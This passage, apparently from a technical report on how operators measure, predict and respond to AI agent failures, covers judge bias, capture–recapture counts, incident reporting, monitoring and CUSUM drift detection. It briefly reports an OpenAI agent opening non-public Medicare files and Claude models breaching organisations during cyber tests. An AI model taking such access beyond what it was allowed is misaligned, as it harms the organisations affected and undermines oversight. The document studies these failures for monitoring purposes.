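The judge's uncorrected scores ranked Gemma and Qwen in the wrong order, and the usual correction more than doubled the error. The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's, so its error rates on one model did not apply to the other. Measuring them separately for each model removed most of the bias but made the interval too wide to be useful. PPI++, a method that starts from human labels for each model, ranked the two correctly but overstated the gap between them.

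The error is unusually large because these are small models answering exam questions and the judge was close to useless on Gemma's answers. But the same problem can arise with agents. An operator who measures a detector's errors on one agent and applies them to another can make a wrong ranking worse. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates for each model and making weaker claims when those rates differ between models.

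The correction formula fails when the detector flags nothing, because it then gives zero or less whatever the true failure rate is. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders, using generated test conversations instead of real customer ones. The automatic pass/fail gate flagged none of 100 conversations, but people who read them found 23 separate defects.

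The gate recorded a failure only when the agent crashed, returned no response or broke a hard-coded rule. A judge model also reviewed the conversations, and in a later set of 220 it flagged a suspected bug in 125. The gate didn't use these flags, so none of them counted as failures. The result of zero failures therefore reflected how the developers had set up the gate and gave almost no information about the agent.

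Zhang, Wang and Lei also estimate that if such a gate flagged 10% of conversations, the true failure rate would be 29–56%. They describe this as a rough illustration, partly because nobody had measured the gate's specificity. If the gate wrongly flagged 10% of good conversations, the same formula would give a true failure rate of zero.

### Combining a judge with random checks

A safer method is to apply the judge to every run and measure its bias on a random sample from the same period. Suppose a judge flags 12% of this month's 10,000 runs, and an expert checks a random sample of 400 from all 10,000. The judge flagged 11% of the sample, but only 8% had failed, so it overestimated the sample's failure rate by three percentage points. Subtracting those three points from 12% gives an estimated failure rate of 9% for the month.

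If the judge's error rates change next month, that month's sample will reflect the change, and so will the correction. Lee and colleagues object that this method is biased when the checked runs come from a workload with a different failure rate. Their objection is a good reason not to reuse last month's labels, but it doesn't apply when the checked runs are a random sample of the runs the operator wants to assess.

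PPI++ refines this calculation by giving less weight to a less useful judge. If the judge is useless, the estimate relies only on the expert's sample, so the operator risks little by including a judge.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* combines the two sources in a similar way. GPT-5.6 Luna labels every session, and each session also has a 10% chance of being checked against the true outcome. For 10,000 sessions, that would mean about 1,000 checks, or 167 hours of expert time. According to the study, an operator could probably do most of the checking early on.

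### Counting with two detection channels

Capture–recapture uses the overlap between two ways of finding failures to estimate how many both missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate fish populations by marking a catch, releasing it, and checking what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose the 260 known failures in the audit example came from two channels. Customer complaints revealed 160, a detector whose flags a person confirmed revealed 125, and 25 appeared in both lists. Complaints therefore caught 25 of the detector's 125 failures, or 20%. If complaints also caught 20% of all failures, the total is

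160 × 125 ÷ 25 = 800

This estimate matches the true number of failures, and the operator didn't have to check any unflagged runs. The calculation assumes that the channels are independent, meaning that a failure is equally likely to lead to a complaint whether or not the detector found it.

This assumption fails when both channels miss the same kinds of failure. Suppose half of the 800 failures are convincing wrong answers that neither customers nor the detector can recognise. The two channels still find 160 and 125 failures, but all of these come from the other 400, so about 50 appear in both lists. The larger overlap makes the channels look more thorough than they are, and the estimate becomes 160 × 125 ÷ 50, or 400, which omits every convincing wrong answer.

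In the ordering-agent study, two people independently read the same 80 conversations. One marked a defect in 15 and the other in nine, including eight that both marked. The formula estimates a total of about 17 defective conversations, which suggests that the pair missed only one. But both worked from transcripts alone, so neither could have recognised an error that only the menu or the order records would reveal.

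Two judge models are also likely to miss the same kinds of failure. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which models reviewed an answer key with planted mistakes. A single reviewer caught wrongly added items six to seven times as often as missing ones. Both judges could therefore overlook a missing step, such as the shop's second search for the graphics card.

Chang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Agent Screening*, work out what the overlap does establish. In their setting, several agents select items for a human expert, who judges only the selected ones. If an item that one agent finds is at least as likely to be found by another, the capture–recapture figure is a lower limit on how many items the agents missed. In their invented example, three agents select 200 of 1,000 papers, and experts accept 120 of those:

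| Accepted papers selected by | Number |
|---|---|
| The first agent only | 30 |
| The second agent only | 30 |
| The third agent only | 30 |
| Exactly two agents (6 for each pair) | 18 |
| All three agents | 12 |

Among the papers that the third agent did not select, the first two agents each found 30 that the other missed, and both found another six. All three agents must therefore have missed at least 30 × 30 ÷ 6, or 150, acceptable papers. They found 120 of at least 270, or at most 44%.

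The estimate can also be too high. If customers complain only about wrong prices and the detector finds only wrong stock reports, the two lists never overlap and the formula divides by zero. For such cases, Chang and Zhang suggest applying the method separately within each type of item.

Adding more agents doesn't solve the problem. Chang and Zhang prove that, without assumptions about how the agents err, only judging items outside the selection can determine how many they missed. Checking a random 192 of the 800 unselected papers would estimate the number missed to within 50, and the sample needn't grow with the number of agents. For the shop, a high capture–recapture estimate of missing failures is a useful warning, but a low estimate is no reason to skip the random checks.

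### Occurrence, discovery and disclosure

Reported failures also arrive late. A failure has a date on which it happened, a date on which someone discovered it, and sometimes a date on which the operator told others. A case from 2026 shows how far apart these can be. An OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The dates below follow Australian time:

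| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since the event |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opened the files | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team had documented it | 12 August at the latest | 54 |
| OpenAI emailed the responsible agency | 10 September | 83 |
| The agency's staff saw the email | 11 September | 84 |
| The government announced it | 24 September | 97 |

Every date except the last comes from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents released to the Australian parliament. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported the announcement and the prime minister's complaint about OpenAI's delay. He also said the investigation would examine why the government's own systems hadn't detected the access. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

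Anthropic took a similar time to disclose breaches by its Claude models. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) that the company disclosed the breaches on 30 July and that the tests dated back to April.

Delays like these make recent months look better than they were. Suppose a team has 100 failures every month. Forty come to light in the same month, 30 in the next and ten in the month after, while 20 never do:

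| Month | Failures that occurred | Known at the end of September |
|---|---|---|
| June | 100 | 80 |
| July | 100 | 80 |
| August | 100 | 70 |
| September | 100 | 40 |

The number of known failures halves between July and September, although nothing has improved, because many of September's failures have not surfaced yet. An operator who records when each failure occurred and when it surfaced can correct for this delay. Half of the failures that ever surface do so in their first month, so September's 40 known failures should eventually become 80. This correction still misses the 20 that never surface, which only an audit sample would reveal.

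*When Errors Become Narratives* recommends that every incident report state how long the failure stayed silent and who noticed it. In the system it describes, finding a silent failure took roughly 10 to 100 times as long as repairing it.

The Medicare and Anthropic cases also involved agents under development or test. OpenAI found the Medicare event in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and the agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of public models. Counting such events with the failures of agents that customers use would mix workloads with different tasks, permissions and monitoring. Pan, Hong and Xie also note that some cyber evaluations in which agents affected real systems took place with ordinary safeguards reduced or switched off. These cases are good evidence about delays, but they don't show how often deployed agents fail.

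### What public databases and reporting laws capture

Public incident databases lose failures at several stages. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists six conditions for an incident to enter a database:

1. Someone can detect the harm.
2. Someone recognises that AI caused it.
3. A record of it exists and survives.
4. The record reaches a person who reports it.
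5. The database picks up the report.
6. The incident fits the database's definition.

If each incident has an 80% chance of passing each stage, 26% of incidents reach the database, compared with fewer than 5% if the chance is 60%. Small differences in this chance between types of failure therefore compound across stages, and the framework predicts that dramatic harm to English-speaking consumers will be heavily over-represented.

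Press interest in AI produces more reports, but individual incidents may get less coverage as the technology becomes routine, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which collects cases of AI misbehaviour that users posted on X, notes that professional developers often can't share transcripts because of confidentiality. It concludes that the true rate is almost certainly higher than its data suggest, but that nobody can tell by how much without the developers' internal monitoring data.

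Even a complete list of incidents would not give a failure rate, because calculating one also requires the number of tasks. Pan, Hong and Xie point out that incident records rarely include that number, and they call for registries that publish how many systems are in use and how many hours they have run or tool calls they have made.

Several laws now require some incidents to be reported, but they cover severe harm from the most capable models:

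| Law | Status in late 2026 | What developers must report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents, such as death, serious harm to health or property, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental-rights law |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents, such as loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, normally within 15 days of discovery |
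| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Serious safety incidents, within 72 hours |

The shop's wrong answer about the graphics card falls outside all three laws. It injured nobody, and the duties in the table apply to the companies that develop the models, not to a shop that uses them. Even the Medicare case probably wouldn't meet California's definition, because it caused no death or injury and the threshold for other harm is very high. A deadline that starts at discovery also doesn't make a company discover a failure sooner.

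This narrow scope is reasonable for laws meant to warn governments about dangerous events. A regulator that received a report of every wrong product search would struggle to find the serious incidents. But the narrow scope also means a developer could comply with all three laws without anyone learning how often its agents fail at ordinary tasks.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers and deployers can collect much fuller data on their own systems, but outsiders can't analyse records that stay internal. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* therefore recommends that researchers work with companies that run AI systems and use their private audit data. It also recommends logging near misses, which are failures that someone caught before they caused harm. Aviation has long collected such reports confidentially, so that people can report mistakes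 without fear of the consequences.

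## Forecasting that an agent will fail or get worse

Random checks tell the shop's operator how often the researcher has been failing, but they come too late for customers who already have a wrong answer. The operator would rather have a warning. Papers on "failure prediction" cover three different tasks, and success at one of them is little evidence about the others:

| Task | Question for the shop | When a useful answer comes |
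|---|---|---|
| Predicting a run's failure | Will this half-finished search end in a wrong note? | Before the run ends |
| Detecting degradation | Does the researcher fail more often than it did last month? | Soon after the change |
| Forecasting degradation | Will the researcher fail more often next week? | Before the change |

An agent that fails a steady 5% of its searches is not degrading. An agent can degrade without any single run looking unusual, when the only change is that wrong answers become more frequent.

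### Confidence halfway through a run

The simplest signal for predicting a run's outcome is the agent's own stated confidence. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this signal with five open-weight models on three sets of hard research questions. The agents could search the web and open pages, and they gave a confidence score from 0 to 100 with each tool call. Each model attempted every question eight times, and a judge model compared the final answers with the known ones.

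Stated confidence separated failures from successes well at the end of a run, with an average AUROC of 0.85. No signal averaged above 0.60 halfway through, including several based on the probabilities the models assigned to their own words. Training a classifier on five signals together did not help either.

In a smaller test, the researchers had a second model, GLM-5.1, read the unfinished traces of GLM-4.7 and look for warning signs such as repeated failed searches. The questions came from BrowseComp, a benchmark of obscure facts that take a long time to find:

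| Share of the run completed | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of the outside monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.555 | 0.622 |
| 50% | 0.560 | 0.680 |
| 90% | 0.701 | 0.767 |
| 100% | 0.933 | 0.806 |

The monitor predicted failure better than the agent's own confidence did until the very end of the run. But given a random failed run and a random successful one, at the halfway point it would rate the failed run as more likely to fail only about two times in three. The test covers one agent and one monitor, and the researchers present it as an illustration.

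Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to agents changing direction during a run. One question asked for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. The agent's confidence fell from 70% to 55% over its first four searches while it tried different combinations of clues. The fourth search led to the right man, Francis L. Bartels, and confidence rose to 95%. The low scores were reasonable for the searches that the agent then abandoned, but they predicted the outcome poorly. Phrases such as "let me try a different approach" appeared in 87% of BrowseComp runs, on average 8.5 times per run.

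The wording of the prompt may explain part of the gap. In the main experiment, models estimated how likely the current step was to produce useful information, rather than how likely the final answer was to be right. The researchers repeated the test with two prompts about the final answer, and confidence again became informative only near the end. That check used one model and two of the three benchmarks, so it weakens this explanation without ruling it out for the other models.

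Early confidence was more useful in programming. On TerminalBench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, its AUROC at the halfway point was 0.66 to 0.78 across the three models tested. The researchers suggest this is because a coding agent's early mistakes stay in the files it has changed, while a web search doesn't change anything. The shop's research agent only searches, so it is more like the web agents.

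Acting on the early signal would achieve little in the research tasks. If an operator stopped every run with confidence below 80% at the halfway point, 68% of the stopped runs would have failed, compared with 62% of all runs. When the same rule was applied at the end of the run, 95% of the runs it flagged had failed, but it caught only 46% of failures. Restarting after a low-confidence finish gave more correct answers than interrupting the agent midway, for a similar number of steps. A restart is harmless after a web search, but it can't undo an action such as issuing a refund.

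### Hard tasks and failing runs

A predictor can get a high AUROC on a whole benchmark by recognising signs that a run is going wrong or by recognising which tasks are hard, so the score does not separate these two abilities.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two programming tasks that one agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved the first task nine times and the second once. A predictor that ignores what happens during an attempt and only gives it its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9, would have an AUROC of 0.90 across all 20 attempts. Within either task its AUROC would be 0.5, because all ten attempts get the same score.

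The researchers split the overall figure into two parts:

overall AUROC = *w* × AUROC within tasks + (1 − *w*) × AUROC between tasks

Here *w* is the share of failed–successful pairs in which the same model made both runs on the same task. It was at most 0.07% in the main collections and 0.16% on τ²-bench. The overall figure therefore shows almost nothing about whether a predictor can tell a failing attempt from a successful one at the same task.

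They then trained predictors on about 80,000 recorded runs of SWE-agent, a coding agent, using three Llama models:

| Predictor | Overall AUROC | AUROC within tasks |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns of the run | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| First 5 turns | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| First 20 turns | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Failure rate of the model's other attempts at the task | 0.95 | 0.50 |

The predictor in the last row has by far the best overall score, even though it uses no information from the run. The within-task score rises as a run goes on, but in a second collection of 67,074 runs from a stronger model, it stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 for the first 20 turns.

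Published tools did no better on that second collection. Before the agent acted, EarlyEval reached an overall AUROC of up to 0.72, but exactly 0.5 within tasks. Dubey's trace monitor, which caught many failures in its own tests, had an overall AUROC between 0.44 and 0.55 during the first thirty steps.

Failures may also become harder to predict as agents improve. Across 17 models in a third collection, the AUROC within tasks was 0.83 for the weakest model and below 0.5 for the two strongest. The models also differ in other ways, so improved capability may not be the cause of the drop. Even so, a monitor tested on an old model may not work on its successor.

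The choice of checkpoint can also inflate results. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt an earlier method that makes its prediction a quarter of the way through each run. It scored 0.63 at that point, but 0.57 after a fixed number of turns that covered about as much of the run. The position of the quarter mark depends on the run's final length, which is unknown until the run ends and scored 0.61 as a predictor on its own.

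Both problems affect the BrowseComp figures, which compare runs on different questions at fractions of their final length. The outside monitor's 0.680 may therefore partly reflect question difficulty and run length. The evidence for the end-of-run signal is stronger. When Li and colleagues divided GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs into hard, medium and easy questions, confidence five steps after the last change of direction still had an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.82 in each group.

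Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded coding runs under a fixed token budget to find out how good an early warning must be. Stopping doubtful runs after five turns increased the number of solved tasks only when the within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93. The early monitors they tested had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.55. The threshold depends on the budget and the tasks, and a replay can't show how a live agent would respond to an intervention.

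Predictions based on difficulty are still useful. The shop gets most questions only once, and it helps to know before a search begins that brand searches fail ten times as often as searches by product name. But such a prediction doesn't change during the run, so it gives no reason to stop the run and start the same search again.

### Auditing a team step by step

Most of these tests involve single agents. In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to audit teams of agents while they work. After each step, the auditor reads the trace so far and either lets the run continue or raises an alarm that identifies the mistaken step and the responsible agent.

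The dataset contains 2,272 traces of agent teams doing mathematics, programming and research tasks, 1,114 of them from failed runs. At least 580 of the failures came from inserting an error into a successful run and continuing from there. For runs that failed on their own, judge models proposed the decisive step and then checked it, using several calls.

The auditor's training had two stages. In the first, it was given pairs of unfinished traces that were identical except that the longer one also included the step with the error. It learned to continue on the shorter trace and raise an alarm on the longer one. In the second stage, it received a reward for naming the right step and agent, with partial credit for coming close.

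On traces held back from training, the auditor did much better than the strongest commercial model in the comparison:

| | AgentForesight-7B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs in which it named the exact step | 59.5% | 54.0% |
| Good runs with a false alarm | 2.4% | 43.2% |

The low false-alarm rate is the more important result. If 2% of a team's runs failed and these rates held, at least a third of the auditor's alarms would be real, compared with a fifth or less for the detectors described earlier, which check finished runs.

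The rate probably wouldn't hold for real teams, though. The test included only good runs that had no tool errors and in which a judge model rated every turn as on track. Real teams often succeed after a failed tool call or an off-track turn, and the test doesn't show how the auditor responds to such runs.

Inserted errors may also have made the failures easier to find. The auditor's combined score for naming the exact step was 77 out of 100 in mathematics and 79 in programming, where most or all of the failures had inserted errors. It was 49 on research tasks, where most failures were natural.

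The auditor also led on Who&When, the benchmark of failed team runs, naming the right step 57.7% of the time against 38.1% for GPT-4.1. But these percentages can't be shares of the same number of runs, because 57.7% fits 15 out of 26 or a multiple of that, while 38.1% fits 8 out of 21 or a multiple. The calculation may have left out runs without an alarm. If so, the percentages don't show which system found more of the mistakes.

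AgentForesight detects errors rather than forecasting them, because it can raise a correct alarm only after the mistake is in the trace. For the shop, that could still be early enough to keep the writer from using a wrong note from the researcher.

### What can get worse when the model stays the same

An operator who changes nothing can still find that an agent fails more often. Even if the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) stay fixed, several other things can change:

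- The provider may alter the default settings or the hidden instructions around the model. It may also put a new model behind the old name, in which case the weights do change without the operator's knowledge.
- The servers that run the model may develop a fault.
- The agent's context or memory may fill up with old, irrelevant or wrong material.
- A tool may get worse, as when nobody updates the shop's catalogue index.
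- The mix of tasks may become harder, as in the shop's advertising campaign, although that isn't degradation.

Anthropic has described the first two causes in its own products. Its postmortem of September 2025 covers three overlapping bugs in the systems that serve Claude. From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. The error affected 0.8% of that model's requests at first, but 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August, after a routine change to load balancing. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, during that period had at least one request go to the wrong servers. Two more bugs began in late August, one of which put occasional Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic finished fixing the bugs in September.

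The company's evaluations had not detected the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations where users had seen these problems. The three bugs also produced different symptoms on different platforms, which made the complaints look inconsistent.

A second account, from April 2026, describes three changes to Claude Code. Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning on 4 March and reversed the change on 7 April. Between 26 March and 10 April, a bug made the agent keep discarding its earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. From 16 to 20 April, an instruction to write more briefly reduced the quality of the agent's code. None of these changes altered the model's weights. Anthropic's tests showed no loss before it added the instruction, but a broader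 set later found a 3% drop on one evaluation.

Both accounts come from the company whose products had failed, but they are unusually specific. They show that even a provider with full access to its own systems can learn from its users about a lasting drop in quality.

### Detecting that an agent has got worse

To detect degradation, an operator has to tell a real rise in failures from a run of bad luck. One standard method, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, keeps a running score of how much better recent results fit a higher failure rate than the usual one. Suppose the researcher usually fails 5% of its searches, and the operator wants to know if the rate rises to 15%:

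1. After each checked search, the operator divides the probability of the result at a 15% failure rate by its probability at 5%, and takes the logarithm.
2. A failure adds ln(0.15 ÷ 0.05), or 1.099, to the score.
3. A success adds ln(0.85 ÷ 0.95), or −0.111.
4. If the score falls below zero, the operator resets it to zero, so that a long good period can't hide a later change.
5. When the score reaches a threshold, here 5, the operator investigates.

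It takes about ten successes to cancel one failure. Once the failure rate has risen to 15%, the score grows on average by

0.15 × 1.099 − 0.85 × 0.111 = 0.070 per search

At that pace it reaches 5 after about 71 searches. The researcher will have made about 11 mistakes by then, seven more than usual. These are averages, and the alarm may come much sooner or later.

A lower threshold detects a change sooner but causes more false alarms. With a threshold of 5, an agent that hasn't changed sets off a false alarm roughly once in 4,000 searches. A threshold of 3 would cut the detection delay to about 43 searches but cause a false alarm roughly once in 500.

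This calculation assumes that someone checks every search. If the operator instead learns of only a fifth of the failures, the visible failure rate rises only from 1% to 3%, and the score grows by just 0.013 per search. The score then takes about 380 searches to reach the threshold, during which the researcher makes about 57 mistakes.

A busy operator may still get the first warning from visible failures. If the researcher handles 1,000 searches a day and an expert checks 20 of them at random, checking 71 takes almost four days. The visible failures from 380 searches could arrive on the first day if customers complain at once.

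An alarm based on visible failures may only mean that customers have started reporting more of the mistakes, so the operator should check a random sample of searches to confirm the alarm.

A change in the mix of tasks can also cause false alarms, as the extra brand searches during the advertising campaign would. To avoid them, the operator can compare each search with the normal failure rate for its type, so that a failed brand search adds less to the score than a failed search by product name.

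CUSUM is poor at finding faults that affect few requests. Suppose a routing error like the one at Anthropic affected 0.8% of the shop's searches and made them all fail. The overall failure rate would rise only from 5% to about 5.8%, and a score designed to detect a 15% failure rate would still tend to fall. Even a score designed for this rise would need about 8,600 checked searches to detect it. An operator would find such a fault sooner by comparing results between servers, regions or customers, if the provider reveals which server handled each request.

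### A drift forecast from a simulation

CUSUM raises an alarm after the change. To forecast a change, the operator would need some earlier sign that reliably comes first.

People sometimes cite *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) for how soon agents begin to degrade. The paper reports that drift becomes detectable after a median of 73 interactions, and that task success falls from 87.3% to 50.6% in systems that have drifted. Both figures come from 847 simulated workflows. The paper describes the simulated agents as having the "behavioral characteristics" of GPT-4 and two Claude models, but does not explain what makes them change over time. The median of 73 interactions may therefore reflect the simulator's design rather than how fast real teams of agents drift.

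The measure of drift is another reason for doubt. It combines 12 quantities, such as answer similarity and tool-call order, over windows of 50 interactions. The first full window ends at the fiftieth interaction, so the median of 73 interactions is not far from the earliest possible reading. The measure also includes how often people have to intervene, so the finding that drifted systems need three times as many interventions partly follows from how drift is defined.

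In the limitations section, Rath describes the data as coming from "enterprise applications in financial services", which is hard to reconcile with the simulation. Rath does not claim to forecast drift and lists predicting its onset as future work. The proposed mechanisms are reasonable hypotheses, especially the idea that old material crowds out what an agent needs, but they need testing on real agents.

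### Is disorder inevitable?

Liu (2026), in *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems*, makes a stronger claim. The paper argues that agent systems become more disordered with every round of interaction unless some fixed external control prevents it. It defines disorder *S* as a weighted average of three losses: information lost between agents, task errors, and inconsistency between sessions. The proposed law is

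*S*(*t*) = *S*₀ × e^(α*t*)

where *t* is the number of rounds and *S*₀ is the disorder at the start. Liu estimates α at 0.0046, which means that disorder doubles about every 150 rounds and grows tenfold in 500. If the law held, operators could forecast when any agent would become unreliable.

The formula can't hold for long, because each of the three losses lies between 0 and 1, so their average can't exceed 1. A system that starts with a disorder of 0.1 would reach this maximum after 500 rounds. The paper also gives two very different values for α. A figure caption gives 0.040 for unprotected systems, which would double disorder every 17 rounds.

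The more serious problem is that the published tables don't follow a system over successive rounds. They vary how many agents a message passes through, how many programs write to the same data, and how many trials the experimenter ran. The results for longer chains of agents are the closest test of the law:

| Agents in the chain | Consistency | Disorder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 87.4% | 12.6% |
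| 3 | 74.1% | 25.9% |
| 5 | 51.8% | 48.2% |
| 10 | 23.5% | 76.5% |

If disorder grew exponentially, each additional agent would add more than the one before. In the table, the second and third agents add about 13 points each, while the last five add about six each. This looks like ordinary compounding, in which every handoff loses a similar share of what is left. That is a good reason to keep chains short, but it doesn't show that a chain gets worse over time.

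Other results contradict the claim more directly. According to the paper, more complex systems should be more disordered, but when programs read and wrote the same data, corruption fell from 34% with two programs to 7% with ten. The relay tests lost no information when they used a protocol that confirms each message, which is hard to reconcile with the statement that controls can slow disorder but never eliminate it.

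The theoretical argument doesn't make up for this, because it assumes most of its conclusion. Two of its 22 premises are that errors accumulate and that agent systems have no way to remove them. But agents do remove some errors, as the BrowseComp agent did when it abandoned its early searches.

Over more than 200 consecutive sessions in the paper, the share of rules that agents followed fell from 94% in the first ten to 61% in the last twenty or so. This fits the idea that accumulated memory can degrade an agent, but the data are a single series from the author's own system, and the paper doesn't establish that the later tasks were comparable to the earlier ones.

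### A score that forecasts itself

*ADE-PRF* (Liu, 2026), which builds on the entropy paper, comes closest to forecasting degradation in a real deployment. Its Predictive Reliability Framework combines 20 signals, from processor load to the consistency of answers, into a score from 0 to 100 called the Trust Margin, and forecasts that score eight hours ahead. Over 15 days with six agent profiles, it produced 380,227 forecasts. The best of its methods was wrong by 1.2 points on average, and 99.65% of forecasts fell within ten points of the later score.

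These figures compare the forecasts with a later value of the same score, so they show that the score is predictable, but not that agents fail more tasks when their scores are low. To find out, the operator would need to check a random sample of tasks at high and low scores.

The average error is also less impressive than it looks, because any score that changes slowly is easy to forecast for the next eight hours. The natural comparison is a forecast of no change. A ten-point tolerance is also wide for a score that only ranged from 53.8 to 93.0.

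The same method predicted the direction of change correctly 76.8% of the time. According to the paper, the score fell over the following eight hours in 76.8% of cases, so if the two figures cover the same cases, always predicting a fall would have been just as accurate.

The 15 days contained only two episodes of degradation, too few to estimate how often the framework would miss one or raise a false alarm. The number of forecasts does little to make up for this, because forecasts made moments apart rely on almost the same data.

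About three quarters of the time, the combined forecast was also too optimistic. Liu defends this as a deliberate choice that "avoids inducing undue operational anxiety", and checks the forecast against a more neutral method before issuing alerts. This bias is a serious fault in a warning system, whose main job is to alert operators before they have another reason for concern.

The shop knows about some changes in advance. A provider may announce when it will retire a model, and the shop's marketing staff know when a campaign will start. Before those dates, the operator can use tasks with known answers to test the new model, or to test the agents on the expected mix of searches. This is a test rather than a forecast, so it requires no theory of how agents decline.

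## Reassigning tasks on the strength of a forecast

If the shop's operator expects the researcher to get worse, one response is reassignment, which means giving a task to a different agent because of what someone believes about the first agent's reliability. Moving a task has a cost, since the new agent may charge more, take longer or need its own instructions and tests. The move is worthwhile when

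expected drop in failure probability × loss from a failure > cost of moving

If a wrong answer about a graphics card costs the shop $200 in lost sales and moving one search costs $5, the drop has to exceed 5 ÷ 200, or 2.5 percentage points, to justify the move. For a question about a cable, where a wrong answer costs $10, the drop would have to exceed 50 points, so the operator should leave those searches where they are.

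A forecast affects the first term. Suppose the researcher and another agent both fail 5% of searches, and a forecast gives a probability *q* that the researcher's failure rate will rise to 15% next week. Moving the searches to the other agent would lower the expected failure rate by 10*q* percentage points, so the operator should move them if *q* is above 25%.

This assumes the other agent won't get worse at the same time. If both agents use the same out-of-date catalogue index or rent the same model, one fault will probably degrade both. The shop would then pay $5 a search for no benefit.

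### When both failure rates are uncertain

Operators rarely know either failure rate well. Suppose an expert checks 100 random searches by each agent and finds eight failures by the researcher and four by the alternative. The measured drop is four points, which is above the 2.5 that the rule requires. Its standard error is

√(0.08 × 0.92 ÷ 100 + 0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 100) = 0.033

The 95% interval therefore runs from −2.6 to 10.6 points. On these figures alone, the alternative has about a 12% chance of being the worse agent.

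The interval doesn't have to exclude zero, because the rule depends only on the expected drop. But the expected drop is usually smaller than the measured one, since an agent that looks better in a small test has often been lucky. Suppose the operator knows from experience that the true gap between two such agents varies around zero with a standard deviation of three points. A standard correction then shrinks the measured drop:

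expected drop = 4 × 3² ÷ (3² + 3.3²) = 1.8 points

That is less than 2.5, so the operator should keep the researcher. If the expert had checked 400 searches by each agent and found the same failure rates, the standard error would be 1.7 points and the expected drop would be about three points, enough to justify the move.

### Cheaper responses

The rule compares moving a search with doing nothing, but the operator has other options. The table uses invented figures for a researcher that now fails 10% of searches. Its reviewer, like the checker in an earlier example, corrects 60% of wrong answers and makes 2% of correct ones wrong.

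| Response | Cost per search | Failure rate afterwards | Cost plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0 | 10% | $20.00 |
| Second attempt by the researcher | $0.50 | 8% | $16.50 |
| Review by another agent | $1 | 5.8% | $12.60 |
| Move to a different agent | $5 | 6% | $17.00 |
| Check by a person | $9 | 1% | $11.00 |

Moving the search satisfies the rule because it lowers the failure rate by four percentage points, but every other response except doing nothing costs less overall. Having a person check the results costs least, but an expert wouldn't have time to check all 1,000 searches a day. The operator could use the reviewer for most searches and have people check only those for the most expensive products. A second attempt helps little here because the researcher often repeats its mistake, such as searching for the same misspelled brand.

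In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) suggest basing the response to a failed subtask on whether the damage can be undone. If it can, the system can reassign the subtask automatically. If it can't and the subtask is important, the system should stop the work or call a person. They also consider the work lost when a task changes hands midway. They warn that a task may bounce between two barely qualified agents, and suggest waiting periods or higher fees for frequent reassignment. The paper is a proposal and contains no experiment.

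### How MeshHeal withdraws work from an agent

Review and reassignment can also work together. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MeshHeal*, describe a network of agents without a central orchestrator that responds to gray failures in this way:

1. A neighbouring agent with the same skill scores each output three times on a scale from 0 to 1, and the system takes the median.
2. If the median is 0.40 or less, or the three scores disagree strongly, two reviewers score the output, read each other's reasons and score it again.
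3. If their average is 0.40 or less, the reviewers write a correction that replaces the output. The low score still counts against the agent that produced the original.
4. The system compares the agent's last eight scores with its neighbours' scores on the same type of task.
5. An agent that falls behind changes from "normal" to "watched". It keeps working, but two reviewers check everything it produces. An agent that falls further behind becomes "isolated" and receives no ordinary tasks.
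6. After ten tasks, an isolated agent can receive a real task as a probe, which two reviewers check. If its scores have recovered, it becomes watched again and later normal.

For the comparison in step 4, the system calculates each agent's average shortfall, which is how far its scores lie below those of its neighbours. It then computes

*z* = (agent's shortfall − neighbours' median shortfall) ÷ spread of the neighbours' shortfalls

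The spread has a minimum value of 0.10, so if the neighbours all perform alike, an agent that scores 0.2 below them has a *z* of 2. An agent is watched when *z* reaches 1.2 and isolated when it reaches 2 on two updates in a row. Chen and colleagues chose these thresholds by experiment, to balance slow detection against false isolations. The thresholds don't account for how serious a failure is, so an operator whose failures are serious might want lower ones.

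### What MeshHeal achieved

The main test used six agents and three benchmarks of reasoning, mathematics and general knowledge. Each run had 504 tasks. At task 253, two of the agents switched from gpt-oss-120b to Llama-3.2-1B, a model roughly a hundred times smaller, and they used it for reviewing as well as for their own work. Every system in the comparison faced the same switch:

| System | Accuracy before the switch | Accuracy after the switch | Tokens per task after the switch |
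|---|---|---|---|
| MeshHeal | 83.1% | 83.9% | 51,000 |
| Symphony (three parallel plans and a vote) | 82.7% | 80.7% | 115,000 |
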